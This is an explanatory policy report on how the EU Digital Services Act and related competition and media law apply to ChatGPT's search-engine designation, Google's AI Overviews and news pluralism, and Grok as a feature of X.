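The Commission's thinking first emerged in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, where an unnamed official compares ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request. The official adds that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot integrated into a social network, as Grok is. By 30 July, Stan (2026) had reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* that the designation might come as soon as August. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms.

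The DSA already applied to ChatGPT before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that since 2024 both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, had treated it as an online search engine subject to the ordinary duties. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue now that its search feature is not a search engine. It has more room to argue this about the rest of the product, because it counts the users of ChatGPT search, while the Commission designated "ChatGPT".

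The three services have four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports give another date, such as Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, which also mentions four months but puts the deadline in late November, only three months after the designation. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI provides ChatGPT in the EU from Ireland.

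On 3 September, Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) in Hamburg noted in *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had not published the full text of its decision. The legal commentary discussed here relies on the press release. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a company can contest its designation in the EU courts, as Amazon and Zalando did. It has two months and ten days from notification to do so. If the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August, that period ended around 10 November. No challenge by OpenAI is publicly known, though the court announces new cases with some delay. There is also no sign yet that OpenAI has received a formal request for information under its new status.

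### Websites, results and the index

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users enter queries "in order to perform searches of, in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The service must return "results in any format" that contain information related to what the user asked for. Each quoted phrase fits some of what ChatGPT does.

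The part of the definition about websites is easy to apply when ChatGPT searches the web. OpenAI says that the search feature uses outside search providers and content from partners, and publishers can keep their pages out of it. Lorente and Gardhouse do not think these gaps in coverage matter, since the words "in principle" allow for them and Google's index also covers only a fraction of the trillions of pages on the web. The partnerships are more relevant to media pluralism than to the definition. Publishers with an agreement might appear in answers more often than those without one, and OpenAI would have to check whether that happens.

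Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from its training alone. They reason that it meets the same need as a search engine because its training text covers much of the internet and it can respond to questions on any subject. They also cite a 2024 study by Hernandez and colleagues, who found that the step a model takes from one fact to a related one is often close to a simple linear operation on its internal representations. In that sense, the model looks facts up much as a search engine consults an index.

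This is the weakest part of their case. The study concerns how a model stores facts, whereas Article 3(j) describes a search of websites, and a model that answers from its parameters searches none. A printed encyclopaedia can also be used to answer questions on almost any subject, but it is not a search engine. The difference matters in elections because a model has no record of candidates who registered after its training ended. Without a search, it can only reply that it lacks this information or make up names.

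The phrase "any format" was always likely to help the Commission. As Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi stress in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Article 3(j) does not require a list of links. Google and Bing, which are undoubtedly search engines, also include generated summaries in their results. But the definition still refers to results for "requested content", which suggests existing content that the user wants to find. A list of candidates already exists on a town's website, but advice on which of them to choose, tailored to one voter's concerns, may not exist until the model writes it.

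Recital 119 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, after the Digital Services Act, describes a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Under the recital, a chatbot may count as an online search engine if it searches in principle all websites, "incorporates the results into its existing knowledge" and then generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". This addresses the most obvious difficulty with treating a chatbot as a search engine, which is that one answer can mix what the model has just retrieved with what it learned in training.

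A recital, however, helps to interpret a law but creates no duties, and this one belongs to a different regulation. It also covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" it performs searches. Lorente and Gardhouse rely on it for a technology-neutral reading that would include ChatGPT without web access, but that wording seems to cover only the search function.

Article 3(q) determines who counts towards the 45 million threshold. It defines an "active recipient" of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and then seen information that the service has indexed and presented. When ChatGPT searches the web, it uses outside providers that have an index, so users of the search feature count. Lorente and Gardhouse would include all ChatGPT users, because the software decides when to search and users cannot easily tell whether it has done so. The designation does not depend on including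 everyone, because the search feature alone had 159.1 million users. OpenAI would still have been over the threshold if the Commission had disallowed seven out of ten of them.

Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argue from the law's purpose for a broad reading of all these phrases. They note that the Commission's December 2025 decision against X took a "functional approach" to the word "provider" and looked at substance over form. No court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI when they wrote, in February 2026. They also treat ChatGPT's effects on publishers and markets as evidence that it belongs in the category, which seems to get the order wrong. A provider must assess these risks after designation, and even a harmless service with 45 million users would have to do so.

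### Can the author of an answer be an intermediary?

The deeper objection concerns the term "intermediary service". The DSA defines three kinds. A *mere conduit* transmits information, as an internet access provider does; a *caching* service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission; and a *hosting* service stores information provided by users at their request. Search engines are not among them. During the negotiations the Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to name search engines separately, with the same protection from liability as caching services, but the final text does not do this.

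Lorente and Gardhouse place search engines under hosting, arguing that they store people's queries to improve and personalise results. ChatGPT likewise keeps prompts so that users can return to a conversation. The argument is a little strained, since hardly anyone types a question into Google in order to have it stored. But the same difficulty applies to Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, so it is not a reason to exclude ChatGPT in particular.

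Lorente and Gardhouse report that Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, in a 2023 article on regulating large generative models, argued that these models do not fit the definition of hosting because users request the text but do not provide it. They drew on a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could lose the protection of a host if it stopped being neutral, for example by helping to promote sellers' offers. A company that generates the text itself interferes far more than one that promotes someone else's.

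Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, makes a similar point in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore. The law presumes that an intermediary stays essentially neutral and so has no editorial responsibility. Bassini sees a fine line between compiling other people's content and editing it, and thinks most generative AI output counts as editing. Mast agrees that some provisions fit badly, since even ordinary search engines are a special case in a law about third-party content, but he considers it reasonable to classify ChatGPT as a search engine.

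Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the model's answers are not hosted content. They rely instead on two things that users provide, their prompts and the "custom GPTs" described below. These may be enough to make ChatGPT a hosting service, but that would do little to address political slant, because a slanted answer is neither a prompt nor a custom GPT.

A better reply is that neutrality matters for liability, not for the duties to assess and reduce risks. The eBay judgment concerned whether the company was exempt from liability for its sellers' listings, and recital 41 of the DSA states that those duties are independent of the question of liability. OpenAI could therefore be responsible for ChatGPT's sentences, as a publisher would be, and still have to assess how they affect elections.

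The objection still has some force, because Article 3(j) begins with the words "intermediary service" and an intermediary has to stand between two parties. ChatGPT stands between the user and the websites when it searches the web, but the websites are no longer involved when it writes from its training. Bassini's doubt is therefore strongest for answers written from training, which also fit the rest of the definition worst.

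### The platform label and liability

The European Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission uses "hybrid" to mean a service that both converses and searches, whereas Lorente and Gardhouse had used it half a year earlier to mean a service that is both a search engine and an online platform.

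Under Article 3(i), an online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates users' information to the public. Recital 14 explains that this means making the information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Private prompts do not meet this test. Shared links to a conversation come closer, but ChatGPT has no public feed or directory where strangers could find them. Lorente and Gardhouse think custom GPTs meet the test in most cases. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with instructions and files. If its maker publishes it, any registered user can find and open it. For instance, a party activist could publish one that advises voters, and its instructions would be the kind of third-party content the DSA was written for.

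The number of Europeans who use custom GPTs is unknown, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether custom GPTs would pass the threshold for a very large platform. Lorente and Gardhouse still want OpenAI's risk assessment to cover them. The Commission's press release does not mention them. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks that besides being a search engine and a platform, ChatGPT acts as something close to a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for this third function.

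His comment appears in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a "liability shield". Online platforms are hosting services, which are not liable for illegal material that their users store as long as they do not know about it and remove it promptly once they do. If ChatGPT were a platform, OpenAI could claim that the answers were in some sense user content, because users' prompts had produced them, and that it merely hosted them.

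Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells voters that a mayoral candidate was convicted of fraud. If the sentence counts as hosted content, the candidate can hold OpenAI responsible only if it fails to act after she notifies it. If it counts as OpenAI's own statement, she can sue directly under national defamation law.

The label alone would not have decided such a case. The exemption protects a host only for information that a user has provided, and recital 18 rules it out for information that comes from the provider itself. So the platform label would have given OpenAI an argument, and probably not a very good one. Nor does the search label close the matter. If search engines are hosting services too, as Lorente and Gardhouse believe, OpenAI could try the same argument anyway. For a political lean the shield matters little, because an answer that favours one party is normally lawful and there is nothing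 to be liable for. Only the duties on systemic risk reach it. (The search label may also have consequences under the Digital Markets Act, which covers search engines but does not list generative AI.)

### Which answers the designation covers

A voter asks ChatGPT who is standing in her town's council election. The software searches the web and gives her a list of names, with links to the town's website and a local newspaper. She then says she worries mainly about rents and asks whom to vote for. The software may search again, or the model may answer from the pages already retrieved and from its training.

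The Next Web relays a report by Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck of Politico, who consider the designation too narrow to cover most of ChatGPT's conversations. They think the DSA should apply when the chatbot names the candidates but may not when it discusses whom to choose.

That would be an odd place for a boundary, at least where slant is concerned. A list that names four of the six candidates is a serious fault, but anyone with the official list can detect it. The second answer is harder to check and is more likely to affect a vote. OpenAI would also control the boundary, because its software decides when to search. If the company made ChatGPT search less often, its duties would shrink although people went on asking the same questions. According to the figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, 46 percent of queries trigger a search, so a strict version of the narrow reading would exclude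 more than half. (That figure does not separate political questions from requests for recipes or computer code.)

The boundary is also hard to draw within a single conversation. If the newspaper's article on the candidates is still in the text the model works from, the advice about rents depends partly on a search, even if the software did not run a new one. Recital 119 describes a chatbot that adds search results to its existing knowledge and produces one output, which fits such an answer fairly well. A regulator could reasonably treat everything after the first search as covered.

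Vermeulen and Lemoine make a broader argument based on Article 34(1), which requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". They think there is a case that the chat function is such a related system. In its press release, the Commission similarly claims powers to examine the functions behind the designated services and, where applicable, "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine also observe that the designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social-networking component but not for its messaging. However, the Snapchat example also shows that part of a popular app can fall outside a designation.

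Calling the chat function a system "related" to search is a little strange, since most users would describe search as an accessory to the chat. The language model is much easier to classify. It writes the answer after every search, so it is part of the search service on any reading. To explain a political lean in those answers, OpenAI has to examine the training data, the feedback and the system prompt, which also shape the answers the model gives without searching.

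The narrow reading would therefore mainly change what OpenAI has to test. It would have to measure the range of views in answers that draw on the web, but could leave out a conversation about whom to vote for that involved no search. But if the company retrained the model or rewrote the system prompt to reduce political skew in the answers that use search, its other answers would probably change too, not necessarily for the better, and a careful provider would want to check them.

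Before the decision, Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, said the Commission could designate either the search function alone or everything the model can do, with much heavier duties in the second case, as PYMNTS reported from Politico. The Commission chose the search category but named the whole product. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, has asked the Commission to clarify what this means. She considers ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and worries that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, escape the strictest duties. Political advice given without a web search could escape them too. The first formal request for information may clarify the scope more than commentary can, because the Commission will have to specify which answers and systems it wants to know about.

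### Personalised answers and Article 38

The duty in Article 38 to offer a version without profiling applies only to recommender systems. Bassini asks when a chatbot has such a system, and notes that the answer could greatly affect a business built on adapting to its users. Several quite different parts of ChatGPT could count as one.

ChatGPT's selection of web pages is the clearest example of a recommender system. The DSA's definition includes systems that prioritise information "as a result of a search", and ChatGPT has to choose which pages to read and which to cite. If OpenAI uses a person's history to make this choice, the version without profiling would pick sources about the council election as it would for a stranger. The directory of custom GPTs, where it suggests some to a user ahead of others, is an ordinary recommender system like those in app stores. The definition mentions only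 online platforms, so the directory may be even easier to bring under it if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that custom GPTs make ChatGPT an online platform.

It is far less certain that the text ChatGPT composes counts as a recommendation. If ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats that a user votes Green, it might mention the Green candidate first. The effect on the reader resembles that of a personalised ranking, and Zhang and Xiao's experiment with voter profiles suggests that it can be large. But ChatGPT wrote a paragraph rather than ordering existing items, so a court might well decide that it recommended nothing.

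Even if Article 38 does apply to the text of ChatGPT's answers, its effect would be modest. OpenAI would have to let users switch off profiling, but it could keep personalised answers as the default. A user could also still write "I usually vote Green" in the question, and an answer that took this into account would be what she asked for. Answers produced without profiling can also lean politically, though in the same direction for everyone. If Article 38 turned out not to apply to anything in a chatbot, OpenAI would still have to examine personalisation as one of the causes of risk under Article 34.

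Advertising raises fewer problems of definition, because an advertisement in a chatbot is third-party content like any other. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, which the company describes as labelled, separate from the answers and without influence on them. Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements, which could help researchers see who pays to appear near political questions but would not show whether the payments affect the answers.

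### When the first documents are due

The articles on risk assessment, audit and publication set OpenAI's first deadlines. The Commission's press release gives only the date in January 2027, so the later dates in this table are inferences based on the assumption that the Commission notified OpenAI on or very soon after 31 August 2026.

| Step | Likely deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First risk assessment | Start of January 2027 | Due by the day on which the duties begin |
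| First audit report | About January 2028 | The audit is yearly, counted from that day |
| OpenAI's reply to the audit | About February 2028 | One month after it receives the auditor's recommendations |
| Publication of the assessment, the audit and the reply | About April 2028 | Three months after it receives the audit report |

The first large services went through the same sequence after the Commission designated them in April 2023. Their duties began that August, the auditors reported a year later, and the companies published the results in November 2024. OpenAI may finish its audit sooner or publish voluntarily, as Google did with its 2025 assessment.

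If OpenAI uses all the time allowed, the public will see its first assessment about fifteen months after the company completes it. France will elect a president in April 2027, three months after the duties begin. By then, OpenAI should have assessed how ChatGPT might affect such an election. The Commission can demand the assessment immediately, but voters and most researchers may have to wait until a year after the vote to read it.

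A designated service must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. This duty could matter more for a chatbot than for older services. Slaughter and May expect it to be demanding for AI companies, whose models and features change quickly, and note that there is little guidance. The rule is hard to apply when OpenAI replaces the model but leaves the interface unchanged. Users would see no new function, but the political lean of every answer could change immediately. If OpenAI treats the replacement as routine maintenance, the yearly assessment may describe a model that few people still use.

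Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises the makers of other assistants with live web search to start preparing, because the Commission classified ChatGPT by what it does rather than by what OpenAI calls it. An assistant that never searched the web would be much harder to classify as a search engine, even if many people asked it how to vote.

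## Google AI Overviews: generated summaries and access to news

The Digital Services Act applies more clearly to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, than to ChatGPT. They are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine in 2023, so Google has to cover them in its risk assessment. The dispute about them concerns newspapers more than political parties. Publishers complain that people read the summaries and never open the articles behind them. A summary can affect media pluralism through the sources the system uses, the sources it links to, and the sources people go on to visit. Anyone can count the links, but only Google knows exactly which sources the system used and which ones people visited.

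### How Google builds and places a summary

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in 2024, in Germany and several other European countries in late March 2025, and in France on 22 July 2026. *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank Interface, reports that the overviews reach more than two billion users a month and appear in over 60 percent of US searches.

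*Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) describes how the feature works. When someone enters a query, Google finds and ranks pages from its index as usual. Its Gemini language model then combines material from those pages into a short text, a step called grounding. Google puts this text, in effect a single chatbot answer, above the ordinary results, with links to some of the sources.

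Google's AI summaries and search results draw on the same index, so publishers could not at first keep their articles out of the summaries without also removing them from the results. According to heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?*, publishers in 2025 could bar Google from training AI models on their work but not from using it in summaries.

Google has said that it does not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that in September 2025 the group easily obtained them for searches about the German government, and that several still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. When the group tested again a few weeks later, political summaries were rarer. AlgorithmWatch thought Google might have reacted to a complaint, but could not tell. Google can change which political questions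 get a summary without announcing it, which makes political slant harder to measure.

### What the click data can and cannot establish

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US research institute, which analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary link in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. When a summary appeared, they clicked a link inside it in about 1 percent of visits. Interface relies on this analysis for its claim that summaries cut clicks by almost half.

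Pew observed people's normal browsing and did not run an experiment. Google tends to show summaries for questions with a short factual answer, and some people who ask such questions would not have opened a website anyway. Part of the gap between 8 and 15 percent would therefore exist without AI Overviews. The data also cover all kinds of searches, not only those for news.

Other estimates vary widely. Studies collected for the German media authorities in 2025 estimated websites' losses at between 18 percent and more than 50 percent. A group of British news outlets told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that click-through rates had fallen by 89 percent, but these outlets want the CMA to act against Google. Publishers expect to lose 43 percent of their search traffic within three years.

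Google rejects the studies as flawed but has not released data that would refute them, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. In April 2025 a senior manager said that people had been searching more since the feature arrived and that this could also benefit publishers. The manager would not disclose click rates because they were constantly changing.

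More searches could in principle make up for fewer clicks per search, but the increase would have to be large. Suppose that 60 percent of searches show a summary and that Pew's two rates apply to all searches. The average click rate would then be 10.8 percent (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 15), and people would have to search about 39 percent more often to produce as many clicks as before. If the summaries caused only half of the gap that Pew found, about 19 percent more searches would be enough. Google could use its own figures to show whether additional searches have made up for the lost clicks.

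The losses matter for pluralism because they will not affect all outlets equally. Interface expects sites funded by advertising to suffer most, since they need page views, and expects subscription papers and public broadcasters to hold out longer. The damage may come more slowly in countries with strong public funding and readers willing to pay for news. If Interface is right, the outlets most likely to disappear are small and free to read. Losing them would reduce the number of independent sources, even if every summary were accurate and politically balanced.

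### AlgorithmWatch's data request

On 29 October 2025, the day the rules on access to internal data took effect, AlgorithmWatch applied under Article 40(4) of the DSA for Google's figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay inside Google Search and read the AI Overview. It had filed an earlier request, about chatbots and the European Parliament election, on 17 February 2024, when the rules should have started. The Commission put them into practice 20 months later, long after the election.

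AlgorithmWatch sent the new request to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German Digital Services Coordinator. Under Article 40, the German regulator first assesses whether the applicant is a genuine, non-commercial research body, whether the data would help it study a systemic risk, and whether it can protect that data. The coordinator in Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters, makes the final decision. If the Irish regulator approves the request, Google has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the data contain trade secrets, and must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

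The request had not visibly changed the debate by the following summer. Interface's April 2026 brief still relied on Pew and on publishers' own figures, and The Decoder wrote in July that Google had released no data.

A total count of visits would settle the dispute about traffic but reveal little about pluralism. Newspapers in two countries could lose the same share of clicks overall, with the loss spread across all papers in one country and falling mainly on small local ones in the other. Researchers would need figures for each outlet, or at least each type of outlet, and a comparison with similar searches that produced no summary. Google's staggered launch allows such a comparison, because German users had AI Overviews for almost sixteen months before French users did. A drop in Google traffic to German publishers during that time, without a similar drop in France, would be better evidence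 than anything now public.

### Which news outlets the systems cite

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews, Google Gemini and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose. Interface reports that each tool relied heavily on one news outlet, and that the most cited outlet accounted for 34 percent of all journalistic citations. The researchers ran each query only once, so the exact share could change if the test were repeated. Interface also cites an analysis in which the ten most cited news outlets received 80 percent of all mentions in AI Overviews.

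A Swiss study found more mixed results. Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, wrote 84 questions about current events and asked Perplexity and the free version of ChatGPT each one several times, in German and French. The researchers did not ask for sources, but every answer included some, which they sorted by country and type.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
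|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 336 | 840 |
| Citations | 1,730 | 3,583 |
| Different websites cited | 429 | 442 |
| Share of citations from journalism | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| – from Swiss media | 15.3% | 21.9% |
| – from foreign media | 57.9% | 44.7% |

Both systems relied mainly on professional journalism, often from public broadcasters and subscription newspapers. Among the Swiss media they cited, no type of outlet clearly dominated, and Vogler and colleagues call the diversity fairly high. But Swiss media supplied less than a quarter of the citations, although 44 percent of the questions were explicitly about Switzerland. When asked what the Swiss army would spend more money on, ChatGPT cited no Swiss sources, only Reuters, the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, the *Independent* and a British trade website.

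The British and Swiss findings are compatible. IPPR looked at the leading outlet's share, whereas the Zurich researchers looked at outlets' types and countries of origin. A system can cite many kinds of media and still favour one newspaper within a country, or it can balance domestic outlets but cite mostly foreign ones.

Once the researchers have a list of links, they can easily count each outlet's share of the citations, because each link belongs to one website. A common formula converts these shares into an "effective number" of outlets by squaring each share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Ten outlets with equal shares have an effective number of 10. If one outlet had 34 percent of the citations and 33 others had 2 percent each, the effective number would be just under 8, even though the list would contain 34 outlets. An auditor could calculate this for any set of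 answers without reading them.

Viewpoints are much harder to count than sources because someone has to read the answer, decide which claims are political positions and assign them to a side. Source diversity is not a reliable substitute for this work. A summary can cite five newspapers that all reprinted the same agency report and so give only one account of events. A single good article about a pension reform may set out the views of the government, the opposition and the unions.

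In an even clearer Swiss example, the researchers asked which canton the mountain village of Blatten is in, and Perplexity cited the World Socialist Web Site, run by a Trotskyist movement, more often than the Swiss public broadcaster. This nominally widens the political range of the sources considerably, but the answer is Valais whichever site the system consults.

The wording of the answer matters too. According to a BBC study cited by Interface, AI assistants misrepresent news content 45 percent of the time, so an answer that links to a newspaper may not accurately reflect what the newspaper reported. A summary could also cite left-leaning and right-leaning papers equally but take its account of a dispute entirely from one side, which a citation count would miss.

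### Complaints and proceedings

Publishers and campaigners have taken AI Overviews to several authorities, under different laws:

| Authority | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur, Germany | DSA | Complaint of September 2025; no decision publicly known |
| AGCOM, Italy | DSA | Complaint by the newspaper publishers' federation; no decision publicly known |
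| European Commission | EU competition law | Investigation open since December 2025 |
| CMA, United Kingdom | UK digital competition law | Opt-out requirement imposed in June 2026 |
| ZAK, Germany | German media law | Finding against Google in July 2026; Google said it would appeal |
| Autorité de la concurrence, France | Competition law | Complaint of August 2026 |
| Competition Board, Turkey | Turkish competition law | Interim order of 8 October 2026 |

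A national coordinator can receive the DSA complaints, but only the Commission can rule on systemic risks. In 2025 a Commission spokesman told the news site Euractiv that the Commission was examining how AI Overviews work in practice and that the DSA could be relevant. No formal DSA proceedings on the feature are publicly known.

The competition case has gone further. The Commission is investigating whether Google uses publishers' articles without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in the search results. It can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. In August 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use an AI search opt-out that Google had introduced, and what commercial factors affected their decision (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search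 opt-out*). The answers, due by 28 August, may help the Commission decide whether the opt-out is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In October five French publishers' associations added a complaint with evidence from the first months after the French launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, lists the associations).

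Cohen and Davies doubt that an opt-out helps. They separate Google's power over publishers, whose articles it can use on terms that are poor for them, from its power over users, whom it can keep on its own pages. An opt-out affects only the first. If a newspaper withdraws, Google can write the summary from competitors' articles, and the newspaper's link still appears below it. The newspaper loses its mention in the summary and gains hardly any visitors. Withdrawal would help only if so many publishers joined that Google could no longer write a good summary, and each publisher would have a reason to stay in while the others left.

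Small publishers are in the weakest position. In *Denn das ist alles nur geklaut …*, an article in an Austrian trade magazine, Bretschneider (2026) points out that large international brands can build podcasts, memberships and direct visits, while regional and specialist media depend on people finding them through search. Google also has evidence that it can do without the news. Shortly before the European launch, it published an experiment in which removing European publishers' news from its search results had no measurable effect on its revenue.

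An opt-out can even reduce the range of sources. Reputable publishers already block many AI crawlers, and if they also leave AI Overviews, the summaries will depend more on the sources that remain. The Turkish order tries to avoid some of these problems. It lets news sites leave AI Overviews and stay in search, but also requires non-discrimination and terms that reflect the value of the content (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). In a complaint of August 2026, a French press association asked the national competition authority to force Google to pay for using articles in the summaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

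### European and German media law

The European Media Freedom Act adds little to this dispute. Article 3, on access to a plurality of media content, obliges member states, not Google. Article 18 applies only to very large online platforms. They must let media outlets declare themselves as such, and before suspending a declared outlet's content or reducing its visibility for breaking their terms, they must normally give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. EU law classes Google Search as a search engine, so Article 18 does not cover it. Nor does it cover ChatGPT under its present designation.

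Extending Article 18 to search engines would achieve little, because it applies when a company accuses a newspaper of breaking its rules. Google makes no such accusation when it places its own text above newspapers' links.

German law comes closer. The State Media Treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states, has rules for "media intermediaries" such as search engines and social networks. Section 93 requires them to disclose the main criteria by which they select and present content. Section 94 forbids them to discriminate against journalistic offerings whose visibility they strongly influence. By definition, a media intermediary collects, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into one overall offering. The states included that condition to distinguish search engines from services such as cable television packages, but it fits AI Overviews awkwardly because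 the feature merges several articles into one text.

Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the German media authorities, propose treating the service's generated text and its links separately. In their view, the generated text is normally the provider's own content, even when it summarises a real article, because the condensed version exists nowhere else. The rules for intermediaries therefore mostly do not apply to the text, but they do apply to the links, which lead to other people's content. A marked quotation would also count as someone else's content.

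Two German court decisions support the view that AI Overviews are Google's own content. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google's autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, even though they reflected what users had typed. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court reached the same conclusion about AI Overviews, in a case a publishing house brought over false statements. Google says it will appeal.

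The media authorities' joint licensing and supervision commission, known as ZAK, adopted much the same division on 14 July 2026. heise online's *AI Overviews* reports that two state authorities had opened the proceedings in January. ZAK found that Google had not met the transparency rules and had discriminated against journalistic offerings, because it puts its own text in the best place on the page and pushes their links down. This reasoning depends on both halves of the division, since putting the summary first would be mere ranking if the summary were a neutral search result rather than Google's own content. ZAK also ruled against Perplexity, but only for lacking a representative in Germany and the required disclosures.

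Oster and Busch use an election to illustrate an odd consequence of the division for political slant. If a system invents false information that could influence voters before a federal election, the provider is liable under general law as the author of the text. But no general law obliges authors to tell the truth, and a false statement about a policy usually breaks no law. The duties of transparency and non-discrimination would be more useful, but they apply to intermediaries and mostly don't cover the text. A true but one-sided summary would be even less likely to break any of these rules.

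Oster and Busch therefore recommend a separate legal category for AI search engines. Providers would have to name and link their sources, explain how they select them, treat journalistic content without discrimination and make especially trustworthy content easy to find. Germany's federal states plan to regulate AI-based information systems in a new media treaty, according to taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026). Such national rules could conflict with the DSA, because the Commission considers itself responsible for the same services.

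### Is the DSA the right law for this harm?

Interface, which builds on IPPR's research, would use competition law first and the DSA second. It attributes the damage to Google's dominant position and its unpaid use of articles, both of which a competition authority can address directly. The DSA has no rule on payment and lets Google make the first assessment of the risk. Interface admits EU competition cases are slow and can take up to five years. It prefers the British system, in which the CMA designated Google in October 2025 and could write rules specifically for AI Overviews within months.

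AlgorithmWatch and the other complainants in Germany think the problem belongs under the DSA. In AlgorithmWatch's view, the DSA obliged Google to assess the risk to media freedom before launching the feature. Oster and Busch argue that competition law may stop Google from favouring itself but cannot replace rules meant to protect diversity. They share the doubt, also raised about ChatGPT, that a law on intermediaries covers generated text, but think the legislators of 2022 would probably have included AI search engines had they foreseen them.

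Each side is right about a different part of the harm. A publisher who wants to be paid has little to gain from the DSA. But a competition authority could make Google pay for every article it uses without widening the range of articles it selects. Payment might narrow that range further if Google signed contracts with a few large publishers and relied on their work. Even if Google paid a fair price for a newspaper's article, its summary could still repeat only one side of it. The DSA at least obliges Google to examine such effects. Interface's proposed measures of success include the share of readers who click through from summaries to news sites and the diversity of the outlets cited. Google could publish both figures in its next yearly risk assessment, without waiting for the competition case to end.

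## Grok: a chatbot inside a platform, and its owner's control over its politics

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came under the DSA as a feature of X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The Commission designated X as a very large online platform in April 2023 but has never designated Grok itself. X has about 115 million monthly users in the EU. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and xAI took over X in March 2025, so the same owner controls the platform, the chatbot and the chatbot's standing instructions. Several times in 2025, changes to those instructions altered Grok's political answers, sometimes within hours. A political lean in Grok can therefore sometimes be traced to a specific sentence in its instructions, whereas one in ChatGPT or Google's summaries might be an accident of training.

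### How X's duties extend to Grok

On X, users can tag @grok in a post to get a public reply, or talk to Grok in a private tab and publish its output. Grok also has its own website and app, which the Commission has not designated. In *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, Yaşar (2026) asks whether X's duties cover the chatbot as well as the posts. As with ChatGPT's chat function, this depends on whether Grok is a "related system" under Article 34(1), a term the DSA does not define.

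Yaşar thinks Grok may well be one of the systems X must assess under the DSA. Recital 84 tells providers to consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to the risks, X's users can open Grok with a click, and Musk announced in 2025 that X and xAI would combine their data, models and staff. If this is right, X must also assess the model behind the chatbot and change it where necessary. Yaşar concedes, as Bassini and Mast do for ChatGPT, that the DSA is an awkward fit for a platform's own output.

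Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, draws partly on company law to conclude that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Yet none of the three annual risk reports she examined mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If a platform can decide which features count as part of its service, it can leave the riskiest ones out of the assessment.

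If Grok is a related system of X under the DSA, X must assess the political answers Grok gives on the platform, whether or not Grok searched the web for them. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI must do the same for answers ChatGPT writes without searching. X's duties don't cover answers given on Grok's own website, even if the same model produces them.

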